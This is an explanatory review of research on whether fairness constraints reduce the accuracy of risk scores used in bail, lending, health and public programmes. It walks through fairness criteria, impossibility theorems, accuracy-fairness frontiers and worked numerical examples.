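# Do fairness constraints reduce predictive accuracy? Evidence from criminal justice, lending and public services

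## What accuracy, fairness and a trade-off mean in risk assessment

A risk assessment estimates how likely a person is to commit a crime while awaiting trial, default on a loan, drop out of school or have some other outcome that an institution wants to predict. Statistical models now produce many of these estimates, and officials use them to decide whom to detain, refuse or help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions where judges had such tools for pretrial decisions. The models often select members of one social group at a higher rate than members of another, or make more mistakes about them. A fairness constraint requires selection rates or error rates to be similar across groups, and researchers disagree about how much it worsens results. Corbett-Davies,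 Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated that fairness constraints on bail decisions in a Florida county would raise violent crime by released defendants by 4% to 9%. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, adjusted models for four programmes that allocate scarce help and found that the share of correctly chosen cases changed by no more than one percentage point.

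### From a risk score to a decision

A model uses recorded facts about a person, such as age and past arrests, to produce a risk score, which estimates the probability that the outcome will occur. To turn the score into a decision, someone sets a threshold and treats people above it differently from people below it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) points out that research on fairness usually reduces the decision to two options, such as detaining or releasing a defendant, or granting or denying a loan. In practice, a judge can also release a defendant under supervision, and a bank can vary the terms of a loan.

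Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four cells of a "confusion table". *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example of 1,500 men on parole, where the outcome to predict is "failure", meaning a new arrest.

| | Predicted to fail | Predicted to succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 600 (true positives) | 400 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
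| Succeeded | 200 (false positives) | 300 (true negatives) | 500 |
| Total | 800 | 700 | 1,500 |

Four measures come straight from the cells:

- Recall, the share of men who failed whom the algorithm picked out: 600/1,000 = 60%.
- False positive rate, the share of men who succeeded whom it wrongly picked out: 200/500 = 40%.
- Precision, the share of men predicted to fail who did fail: 600/800 = 75%.
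- Overall accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right: (600 + 300)/1,500 = 60%.

The base rate of failure is 1,000/1,500, or 67%. A rule that predicted failure for every man would therefore be right 67% of the time, more often than the algorithm, but its false positive rate would be 100%. Overall accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, though few people in criminal justice believe they are. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive.

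### Other measures of performance

Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve) to judge a risk score before anyone sets a threshold. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes the AUC as the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person who went on to have the outcome than to a random person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Moving a threshold changes who goes to jail but not the score's AUC, so the AUC alone may not show the loss of accuracy from a fairness adjustment that works through thresholds.

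If a programme's fixed budget lets its staff reach only 500 people, the relevant measure is the share of the 500 highest-ranked people who have the outcome. This is called precision at top k, with k = 500. The order of people below the top 500 does not affect it. Rodolfa and colleagues point out that once k and the dataset are fixed, precision also determines recall. Precision is the number of correct selections divided by k, and recall is the same number divided by the total number of people with the outcome, which does not change.

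Corbett-Davies and colleagues score a bail rule by its average value of D(p − c), where D is 1 for detention and 0 for release, p is the probability that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of one detention in units of crime prevented. Each detention adds p − c, so the best rule detains exactly those defendants whose p exceeds c. When the number of detentions is fixed, the total cost is constant, so the best rule maximises the crime prevented, which they call public safety.

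Profit works the same way. In an example from *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026), a correct positive decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses 0.5. If p is now the probability of repayment, a lender with those payoffs gains on average whenever p − 0.5(1 − p) is above zero, and so approves anyone with p above one third. Such calculations treat people as interchangeable. Mitchell and colleagues object that refusing someone a loan for education may do far more harm than refusing a similar-sized loan for a vacation home.

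### Five fairness criteria

Write D = 1 if a person is above the threshold, Y = 1 if the outcome occurs, S for the risk score, and a and b for two groups. The criteria that recur in the literature are these:

- Statistical parity: P(D = 1 | a) = P(D = 1 | b). The groups have equal selection rates.
- Equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, b). They have equal recall.
- Predictive equality: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, b). They have equal false positive rates.
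- Equalized odds: equal opportunity and predictive equality together.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) for every score s. A given score goes with the same frequency of the outcome in either group.

Berk and colleagues compare their 1,500 men with 1,000 women, of whom 300 are true positives, 200 false negatives, 200 false positives and 300 true negatives. The women's table differs from the men's only in that half as many women fail. Recall is 60% and the false positive rate 40% for both sexes, so equalized odds holds. The algorithm narrowly misses statistical parity, predicting failure for 50% of women and 53% of men. It misses calibration by a wide margin. Among people predicted to fail, 60% of the women and 75% of the men did. Among people predicted to succeed, 40% of the women and 57% of the men failed.

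The appropriate criterion depends on how selection affects a person. Rodolfa and colleagues argue for recall in programmes that give help, because a false negative is someone in need whom the programme misses, and for attention to false positives where selection is a punishment. Authors differ on which lending outcomes they code as 1. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, uses Y = 1 for repayment and D = 1 for approval. Equal opportunity then means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. An author who codes default and refusal as 1 would call the same condition predictive equality.

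Each criterion also permits decisions that few people would accept as fair. Hardt and colleagues note that under statistical parity, a lender may approve qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how calibration can be abused. Suppose 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a decision maker detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The decision maker uses information about Black defendants to score them at 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores all information about white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but only Black defendants are detained.

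### Conflicts among the criteria

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Florida courts, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that its precision was the same for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings go together. With p now standing for a group's base rate, the cells of any confusion table obey

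false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

This gives 2 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for the men on parole and 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 for the women. If two groups have the same recall and the same precision, and that precision is below 100%, their false positive rates must differ in proportion to p/(1 − p). In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision and recall would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

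Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. The first is calibration in the strict sense that a fraction s of the people with score s have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups.

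Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y. Groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if y = 0 and x = 1. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

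Other pairs of criteria also conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits a 2023 textbook with the result that, when base rates differ, any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that criteria can nearly hold together only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, but how near is a matter of degree. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), later empirical work found that tolerating small violations can make it possible to approximately satisfy several criteria at once, and that better models make this easier. Designers can also apply different criteria at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a method that works under certain conditions by calibrating the scores and equalizing error rates only in the decisions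 based on them.

These theorems limit which fairness criteria can hold together, not how accurate predictions can be, and they apply to human judges as well as algorithms. A court that chooses calibration need not give up any predictive performance, because the true probabilities are calibrated, but it has to accept unequal error rates. A trade-off can also arise without the base-rate conflict. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, but with more people at the high end in one of them. Applying a single threshold led to more detentions and more false positives in that population. Equalizing the rates would still have reduced public safety.

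### Where designers intervene

A designer can try to meet a fairness criterion by changing the training data (pre-processing), the training objective (in-processing) or the thresholds (post-processing).

One way to change the data is to replace each person's attributes or risk score with a percentile within their own group. A Black defendant riskier than 90% of Black defendants then gets the same value as a white defendant riskier than 90% of white defendants. A designer can change the objective by adding a penalty, so that the algorithm minimises error + λ × disparity instead of error alone, where λ is the weight on disparity. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) vary λ in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* to trace the whole range of compromises. Thresholds can be changed without changing the model. For example, a court could detain white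 defendants who score above 4 and Black defendants only if they score above 6.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares three ways to make a model fairer. Altering the data works with any model but offers few guarantees about accuracy. Changing the objective typically gives the best compromise between accuracy and fairness but ties the designer to one type of model. Setting new thresholds requires no retraining. A proof by Wilms and Heitz makes the advantage of changing the objective less clear. They show that, for a wide class of fairness measures, the best compromises all apply group-specific thresholds to the true probability of the outcome, whatever stage the designer works at. If the score estimates that probability well and the law allows the use of group membership, adjusting thresholds should do as well as any other method. Where designers may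 not use group membership, retraining can come close to the same result. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a model without access to the protected attribute still ended up applying group-specific thresholds.

### Faults in the recorded outcome

All these measures compare a prediction with a label, which is the recorded outcome. Label bias means that the label differs from the outcome of interest, and more so for some groups than for others. For example, courts want to predict crime, but their data contain arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Selective labels are labels that exist only for people who received a certain decision. A bank, for instance, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

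Both faults affect the measurement of accuracy as well as fairness. A constraint that lowers accuracy at predicting arrests may raise or lower accuracy at predicting crime, and researchers cannot tell which from arrest data alone.

### Three claims about a trade-off

People who say that fairness and accuracy trade off may mean one of three things. They may mean that the best rule under a fairness constraint cannot outperform the best rule without one on the same objective and data. They may mean that the loss of accuracy is large in practice. Or they may mean that an existing system cannot become both fairer and more accurate.

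Wilms and Heitz define a decision rule as Pareto optimal if no other rule does better on performance or fairness without doing worse on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such rules. The sketch below illustrates this with invented numbers. Fairness is measured as the gap in recall between two groups, and the vertical axis is not to scale.

```
Accuracy
  75%   |                         .   .   .   U
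  74.5% | F   .   .   .   .   .
        |
        |
  71%   |                               E
        +----------------------------------------
          0           4           8           12
          Gap in recall (percentage points)
```

The dotted line from F to U is the frontier. U is the most accurate rule overall, and F is the most accurate rule with no gap. E is the system that an agency uses.

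F cannot be higher than U, because the rules that satisfy a constraint are a subset of all rules, and the best rule in a subset cannot beat the best rule in the whole set. This is what Berk and colleagues mean when they write that accuracy and fairness cannot both be at their maximum "except in trivial cases", and they are right. The claim holds only if U is the true optimum and both rules are applied to the same data and judged by the same measure of success. It does not cover comparisons with a poorly trained baseline or tests against corrected labels.

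In this sketch, the drop from U to F is only half a percentage point, but no theorem fixes its size in general. According to Sharma and colleagues, it depends on the distribution of the data, the fairness metric and the amount of disparity allowed. It also depends on the model's inputs, since the frontier that Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) describe in *Algorithm Design* is specific to a given set of inputs. The bail study measured the drop in public safety, and the study of four programmes measured it in precision at top k. They also used different criteria and populations, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

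E lies below the frontier, so the agency could gain on both counts by moving to F. Whether a real system is in that position matters in US discrimination law. A policy that harms one group more than another can survive a legal challenge if it is necessary to a legitimate interest, but not if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, devised a statistical test for such alternatives and applied it to a hospital algorithm that enrols the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a care programme. In each of seven comparisons, they trained replacement models on half of the data and compared them with the hospital's algorithm on the other half. In the first comparison, the replacement selected sicker patients in both groups. The average number of chronic illnesses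 among selected patients rose from 6.33 to 7.44 for Black patients and from 5.14 to 7.35 for white patients, and the gap between the groups fell from 1.19 to 0.09. Their test supported a cut of up to 64% in the disparity with no loss of accuracy for either group. The hospital's algorithm was so far from the frontier because its designers trained it to predict the cost of care, while Auerbach and colleagues measured success by patients' health.

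## Mathematical results on what a fairness constraint costs

The hospital had room to improve on both counts. Most theorems about the losses from fairness constraints assume instead that an agency knows each person's true risk and already applies the best possible rule. They describe which rule the agency should switch to in order to meet a constraint, and how much it loses by switching.

### One threshold or several

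In the bail model of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the court maximises the average of D(p − c) over all defendants, where D is 1 if a defendant is detained and 0 if released, p is the defendant's risk, and c is the cost of detention. Without a fairness constraint, the court can decide each case separately, and it detains everyone whose p exceeds c. A defendant's group matters only through its effect on p, so the threshold is the same for all groups.

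Statistical parity links the decisions to one another, because the court must detain the same share of each group. Whatever share it picks, it prevents the most crime by starting with the riskiest members of each group and working down until it reaches that share. The best rule thus has a threshold for each group, and the group with the larger share of members above c gets the higher one. Solving the problem with a Lagrange multiplier μ, which measures what the constraint costs at the margin, gives

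t_a = c + μ/w_a and t_b = c − μ/w_b,

where w_a and w_b are the groups' shares of the population. One threshold lies above c and the other below it, and their average, weighted by group size, is c.

The result is harder to prove for predictive equality, because a low-risk detainee adds more to the false positive rate than a high-risk one. The proof works by exchanging low-risk detainees for higher-risk people in the same group. Suppose a court detains ten members of a group who have a risk of 0.2, and releases others in the group who have a risk of 0.6. Eight of the ten would have committed no violent crime. If the court releases all ten, it can detain 20 people with a risk of 0.6 instead, because they also include eight who would have committed no violent crime. The group's false positive rate stays the same, while the number of crimes prevented rises from 2 to 12. The court detains ten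 more people and prevents ten more crimes, a net gain of 10(1 − c), which is positive because c is below 1. An exchange like this can improve any rule that does not follow a threshold within each group, so the best rule must use group-specific thresholds.

The same argument applies to a looser constraint that lets false positive rates differ by some fixed amount, and to a court with a fixed number of jail places, since every value of c corresponds to one number of detentions. But not every method that produces equal rates gives the best rule. Under statistical parity, the designer gets the best rule by ranking people by the percentile of their risk score within their own group, but not by converting each attribute, such as age, to a percentile separately.

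The constraint causes no loss if the single threshold c already gives the two groups equal rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that risk distributions could produce this result but consider it unlikely in practice. Their theorem also assumes that risk varies continuously, so that no block of people has a risk exactly at the threshold. If many people have the same risk, an agency can exchange one for another without loss.

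### The size of the loss

An agency with a fixed number of places can meet a constraint only by removing some people and adding others. Its loss in correct selections is

number of people swapped × (average risk of those removed − average risk of those added).

In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) proved a more general version that does not fix the number of places. Each decision that the constraint reverses adds a loss equal to the distance between that person's risk and c. Replacing someone whose risk is p₁ with someone whose risk is p₂ therefore adds a loss of (p₁ − c) + (c − p₂) = p₁ − p₂, which does not depend on c.

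As an example, take an invented programme with 300 places and two groups of 1,000 people.

| Risk | People in group A | People in group B | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | selects all |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | selects all |
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | selects none |
| 0.1 | 700 | 800 | selects none |

Of the 300 people selected, 150 × 0.6 + 150 × 0.5 = 165 will have the outcome, so precision is 55%. The rule selects 110 of the 220 people in group A who will have the outcome, a recall of 50%, and 55 of the 175 in group B, a recall of 31%.

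To equalize recall, the programme has to replace people in A who have a risk of 0.5 with people in B who have a risk of 0.4. After n swaps, recall is (110 − 0.5n)/220 in A and (55 + 0.4n)/175 in B. These are equal when n is about 41, which gives a recall of about 41% in both groups. Each swap loses 0.1 correct selections, so the programme loses about four of its 165, and precision falls to 53.6%. No other way of equalizing recall gives more correct selections, because their number equals the common recall times the 395 people who have the outcome, and taking the riskiest people in each group first achieves any given recall with the fewest places.

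If B's 100 people at 0.4 had a risk of 0.1 instead, the best rule would still select the same 300 people, with the same precision of 55%. Equalizing recall would again take about 41 swaps, but each would now lose 0.4 correct selections, and precision would fall to 49.6%. The table adds the other criteria.

| Criterion | Swaps | Precision | Swaps if B's 100 are at 0.1 | Precision if B's 100 are at 0.1 |
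|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 55.0% | 0 | 55.0% |
| Equal opportunity | 41 | 53.6% | 41 | 49.6% |
| Predictive equality | 44 | 53.5% | 37 | 50.1% |
| Statistical parity | 50 | 53.3% | 50 | 48.3% |

In this example, the choice of criterion matters less than the risk of the people who would be selected next. The size of the programme also matters because it determines who those people are. With 500 places and the original population, the best rule would select everyone with a risk of 0.4 or more and have a precision of 49%. The next people in B would have a risk of only 0.1, so equalizing recall would take about 58 swaps at a loss of 0.3 each, and precision would fall by 3.5 points instead of 1.4.

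Closing part of a disparity sacrifices proportionally less accuracy than closing all of it. The first people an agency swaps are those closest to the cutoff, whose risks differ least, and later swaps involve people further from the cutoff on both sides. If risk is spread evenly around the cutoff, closing half of a disparity loses about a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it. Menon and Williamson proved that, for measures such as the difference in selection rates, the curve of loss against fairness is convex, meaning that each further step towards fairness loses at least as much accuracy as the one before.

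Real data on diabetes screening show how small the loss per decision can be. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated the diabetes risk of 18,000 patients in a US health survey and assumed that screening benefits anyone with a risk above 1.5%. At that threshold, doctors would screen 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. Screening 85% of each group instead would require thresholds of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. The single threshold misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it, so equalizing recall would require similar thresholds, 0.9% and 2.5%.

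Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that both constraints harm members of every group, since some white patients would have a test that is not worth its cost and some Asian patients would miss a test that is. By the swap formula, if doctors pass over 1,000 Asian patients with a risk just under 2.5%, they miss about 25 cases but save screening costs equivalent to 15 cases, a net loss equivalent to 10. This is the largest loss per 1,000 patients passed over, because the others have risks nearer to 1.5%.

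### A minimum error under statistical parity

The swap formula requires knowing everyone's risk, but a limit in Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) depends only on base rates. If a predictor satisfies statistical parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

The proof uses the fact that, in any group, the share selected (the selection rate) minus the share with the outcome (the base rate) equals false positives minus false negatives, both as shares of the group. The error rate is false positives plus false negatives, so it is at least the absolute difference between the selection rate and the base rate. If two groups have the same selection rate s and base rates π_a and π_b, their error rates add up to at least |s − π_a| + |s − π_b|, which is at least |π_a − π_b|. The higher of the two error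 rates is therefore at least half the base-rate gap. If the selection rates may differ by up to Δ, the lower bound on the sum falls by Δ.

The limit is highest when everyone in one group has the outcome and nobody in the other does. No predictor that satisfies statistical parity can then bring the sum of the two groups' error rates below 100%, although a predictor free of the constraint could be right about everyone. Selecting everybody, for example, satisfies parity but gives an error rate of 0% in one group and 100% in the other. The sum gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so overall error can still be low if the group with the higher error rate is small.

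Equalized odds implies no such minimum. A perfect predictor has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, whatever the base rates, so it satisfies equalized odds. The 2019 paper *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* makes the same point about accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates, and proposes it as an alternative where base rates differ. Better information can therefore eliminate the loss of accuracy from equalized odds, whereas statistical parity requires even an agency with perfect information to misclassify some people deliberately when base rates differ.

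Real predictors are rarely accurate enough for the limit to matter. In the programme above, the base rates are 22% and 17.5%, so the error rates must sum to at least 4.5 points under statistical parity. They sum to 37.5 points with the constraint and 36.5 without it.

Zhao and Gordon also found errors above the theorem's lower limit when they predicted which adults in the 1994 US census earned at least $50,000. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the lower limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates was 19.7 points, but an ordinary neural network's errors already summed to 27.5. They then trained the network against an adversary, a second network that tries to guess a person's sex from the first one's internal features. With a moderate penalty for features that reveal sex, the gap in selection rates fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points, while overall error rose only from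 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as large cut the gap by a further 0.4 points and raised the error to 20.1%. Such a large rise in error for so small a further reduction probably reflects difficulties in training more than any necessary trade-off, and neither figure could have been predicted from the theorem.

### How closely the outcome and group membership align

According to Menon and Williamson, the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends on how far the features that identify likely cases also identify members of one group. They compare two probabilities for a person with features x: η(x), the probability of the outcome, and η̄(x), the probability of belonging to a given group. If people with a high η also tend to have a high η̄, the best unconstrained rule selects that group much more often, and a parity constraint has to reverse many decisions. If the two probabilities are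 unrelated, the best rule may already satisfy the constraint.

One of Menon and Williamson's examples places people evenly on a line from −1 to 1. Everyone to the right of 0 has the outcome, and everyone to the right of a point t belongs to group 1. With t = 0, the outcome and the group coincide, so a perfect predictor selects all of group 1 and none of group 0. With t = 0.5, it still selects all of group 1, but also a third of group 0, and the gap in selection rates falls from 100 points to 67. A constraint that allows a gap of 67 points would then not reduce accuracy. Any stricter constraint reverses some correct decisions, and because each reversal is a certain error, the loss grows in a straight line. When Menon and Williamson let the probability of the outcome rise gradually along the line, the loss became a curve, because some people close to the cutoff were nearly as likely to have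 the outcome as not, and reversing decisions about them added less expected error.

The comparison of probabilities also yields the best rule for an agency that may not use group membership. Under a parity constraint, it should select a person if

η(x) − c > λ(η̄(x) − c̄),

where λ sets the strength of the constraint and c̄ is a constant that depends on the fairness measure. The bar rises with the probability that the person belongs to the group selected more often. A man whose features are typical of women would thus face nearly the same threshold as a woman. If the agency does know each person's group, η̄ is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one threshold per group. For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the risk instead of adding to it. In either case a designer can estimate the two probabilities once and vary λ without retraining anything.

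*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) contains a similar theorem on the "price of fairness", the increase in prediction error that a constraint causes. This increase also depends on the alignment between the target and the protected attribute, and it can be zero. The theorem extends to several protected attributes at once.

### The frontier when fairness means equal errors

Liang and colleagues studied how the inputs available to an algorithm affect the full range of possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. They published a version in 2026 with Kyohei Okumura as a fourth author. In their model, one algorithm is more accurate than another if it has lower error for both groups, and fairer if the difference between the two groups' errors is smaller. Error can be any average loss, such as the misclassification rate or the false positive rate. A pair of group errors is on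 the fairness-accuracy frontier if no achievable pair is at least as good on each group's error and on the gap between them, and better on at least one of these three measures.

The shape of the frontier depends on which group has the lower error when the algorithm is designed for only one of them. Inputs are "group-balanced" if each group has the lower error under the algorithm that is best for it. They are "group-skewed" if one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other. Balance can arise when the same fact predicts different outcomes in different groups. For example, frequent changes of address might signal good credit among high earners, who move for new jobs, and bad credit among low earners, who move after evictions. Skew arises when the inputs are more informative about one group.

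With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from the best point for one group to the best point for the other, and moving along it lowers one group's error while raising the other's. Skewed inputs add a stretch to the frontier where the gap between the groups' errors narrows only if both errors rise.

Liang and colleagues give an example of skewed inputs in which an algorithm's only input is a score of 0 or 1, and half of each group has the outcome. The score matches the outcome for 75% of group r and 67% of group b. Following the score is the most accurate policy for both groups, but it gives group b a higher error rate. Without data on group membership, the algorithm can close the gap only by predicting the opposite of the score for some people in both groups. This raises group r's error rate faster, because the score is more reliable for that group, but the two rates become equal only at 50%,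 which is no better than random guessing. With data on group membership, the algorithm can equalize the rates at 33% by predicting the opposite of the score for one sixth of group r and following it for everyone else.

| Policy | Error in group r | Error in group b |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | 25% | 33% |
| Equal errors, groups unknown | 50% | 50% |
| Equal errors, groups known | 33% | 33% |

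The last row illustrates a general result. When the algorithm can use group membership, every point on the frontier gives the higher-error group its lowest achievable error, and the designer chooses only how much to raise the other group's error.

The theorem implies that some preferences that value both accuracy and fairness can justify making predictions worse for everyone for the sake of equality when inputs are skewed, but none can when inputs are balanced. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that some people have preferences like this, from an experiment in which 31% of subjects preferred a more equal division of money that left everyone with less.

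### What limited data add

All these results assume that the designer knows the true distribution of risk, but a lender has repayment records for only a limited number of borrowers, often fewer from some groups than others. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, worked out how limited data changes the frontier when two groups have to share one linear model, as US lending law is commonly understood to require. In their setup, the designer weights one group's error by λ and the other's by 1 − λ, and fits a model to a sample.

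The fitted model misses the designer's target on the frontier, and the miss affects the two groups unevenly. The target minimises the weighted error, so a small mistake in the coefficients barely changes the total. But neither group's own error is at its minimum there, so the same mistake can lower one group's error and raise the other's by much more than it changes the total. In large samples, under certain assumptions, each group has a chance close to one half of doing better than the designer intended. A model that looks nearly optimal overall may therefore make a different trade-off between the groups from the one its designer chose.

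Equal sample sizes do not solve this problem. In one simulation, Fallah and colleagues drew 30 people from each group but let the features vary more in one group, and errors rose more in that group. In another, they drew 50 people from one group and 30 from the other, with features that varied equally. Errors rose by about the same amount in both groups, because a small sample from one group makes a shared model less accurate for everyone.

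The best way to divide a data budget between groups depends on whether the designer knows how features are distributed in each group. If so, more of the sample should come from the group with the larger weight, noisier outcomes or more variable features. If not, there is a further source of error, which grows with the square of the difference between the groups' ideal coefficients and is smallest when the samples are about equal. The more these coefficients differ, the more evenly the designer should sample the groups.

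Across the whole frontier, the distance between the intended and the actual errors shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people from both groups. In empirical studies, sampling error can easily hide a true accuracy loss of one or two percentage points, and a constrained model may even beat an unconstrained one on a particular test set. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides methods for testing hypotheses about the frontier in large samples.

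### What the theorems hold fixed

The proofs take the objective, the label and the features as given, and a change in any of them can change the answer.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their objective "immediate utility" because it leaves out the long-term effects of a decision rule. They note that letting the cost of detention vary from person to person would not change their results much. An objective can also take into account who benefits. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents. The Black residents lived farther away on average, so their rides cost more. The plan that maximised attendance brought 730 more people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. A plan that gave them half of the rides brought 710, so fairness reduced the gain in attendance by 20 people, or 3%. A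 city that also values an even distribution of rides might prefer the second plan, and would lose nothing by its own standard.

The label matters because p is the probability of the recorded outcome. If the records understate risk in group B, so that the people at 0.4 in the example really have a risk of 0.55, each swap gains 0.05 correct selections instead of losing 0.1. A lender with selective labels, which record outcomes only for the applicants it approved, cannot calculate the frontier exactly without further assumptions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that the observed data can still narrow down where the frontier lies, for certain ways of measuring loss. If the data show that the current algorithm is not on the frontier, the researchers can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for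 both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. They can locate the frontier exactly if the recorded features account for who was selected and people with any given features had some chance of either decision.

The features in a model determine which differences in risk an agency can detect. Removing race and ethnicity from the diabetes model makes it underestimate the risk of Asian patients and overestimate that of white patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimate that, as a result, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one that is not worthwhile. But banning an input can sometimes help. Liang and colleagues consider a regulator who controls the inputs while someone else chooses the most accurate algorithm. If the algorithm may use group membership, banning any other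 input relevant to the decision leaves the regulator worse off than providing a less precise version of it, however the regulator weighs fairness against accuracy. If the algorithm may not use group membership, as in college admissions in California, a regulator with certain preferences may do best to ban an informative input such as test scores.

New features can eliminate the loss of precision from a fairness constraint. Suppose the programme with 300 places obtains a variable that splits the 100 people in group B with a risk of 0.4 into 50 with a risk of 0.7 and 50 with a risk of 0.1. The best rule now takes the 50 people at 0.7, the 150 at 0.6 and any 100 of the 150 at 0.5, and precision rises from 55% to 58%. If 75 of the last 100 places go to group A and 25 to group B, recall is 44% in both groups and precision is still 58%. The loss is exactly zero only because many people are tied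 at 0.5, but the rise in precision does not depend on the tie.

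## Theory and simulations in which the data are biased

A fairness constraint that lowers a model's accuracy on a dataset can raise its accuracy in the population the data describe. This can happen when the data misrepresent one group, because a model that fits the data closely then makes avoidable mistakes about that group. Several theorists conclude that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy often comes from measuring accuracy against flawed data. Which constraint helps depends partly on whether the flaw is in the features, the labels or the way people entered the dataset.

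### Features that are less informative about one group

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct but the features are flawed. They imagine a "construct space" that contains people's true qualities, such as ability. In this space, the most accurate rule for each group also gives the groups equal recall. A designer can't observe these qualities and sees only features such as exam scores, which reflect them imperfectly, especially for a disadvantaged group.

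Imperfect features make it harder to tell the qualified members of a group from the unqualified ones. Dutta and colleagues measure how easy this is, which they call separability, by a quantity from information theory called Chernoff information. If P₀(x) and P₁(x) are the distributions of features among unqualified and qualified members, it equals

C = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u,

where the sum runs over all values of x and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. If they are identical, it equals 1 and C is zero. The less they overlap, the higher C is. When half of the group is qualified, the best rule has an error rate of at most e^(−C).

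If C is the same for both groups, the most accurate rules for the two groups also satisfy equal opportunity, at least when error rates are approximated by bounds of this kind. If C differs, these rules have unequal recall. Equalizing recall then requires a less accurate rule for at least one group, which is the trade-off researchers observe.

In Dutta and colleagues' example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people score 4 on average in both groups. Unqualified people score 0 on average in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, so C is 2 for the advantaged group and 1.125 for the disadvantaged group. Each group's best threshold is midway between its two averages. The table shows the example's ordinary error rates.

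| Group and rule | Threshold | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, most accurate | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged, most accurate | 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Disadvantaged, equal recall | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

Lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold to 2 equalizes recall but raises that group's error from 6.7% to 9.1%. The designer could instead raise the advantaged group's threshold to 2.5, which would raise its error from 2.3% to 3.7%.

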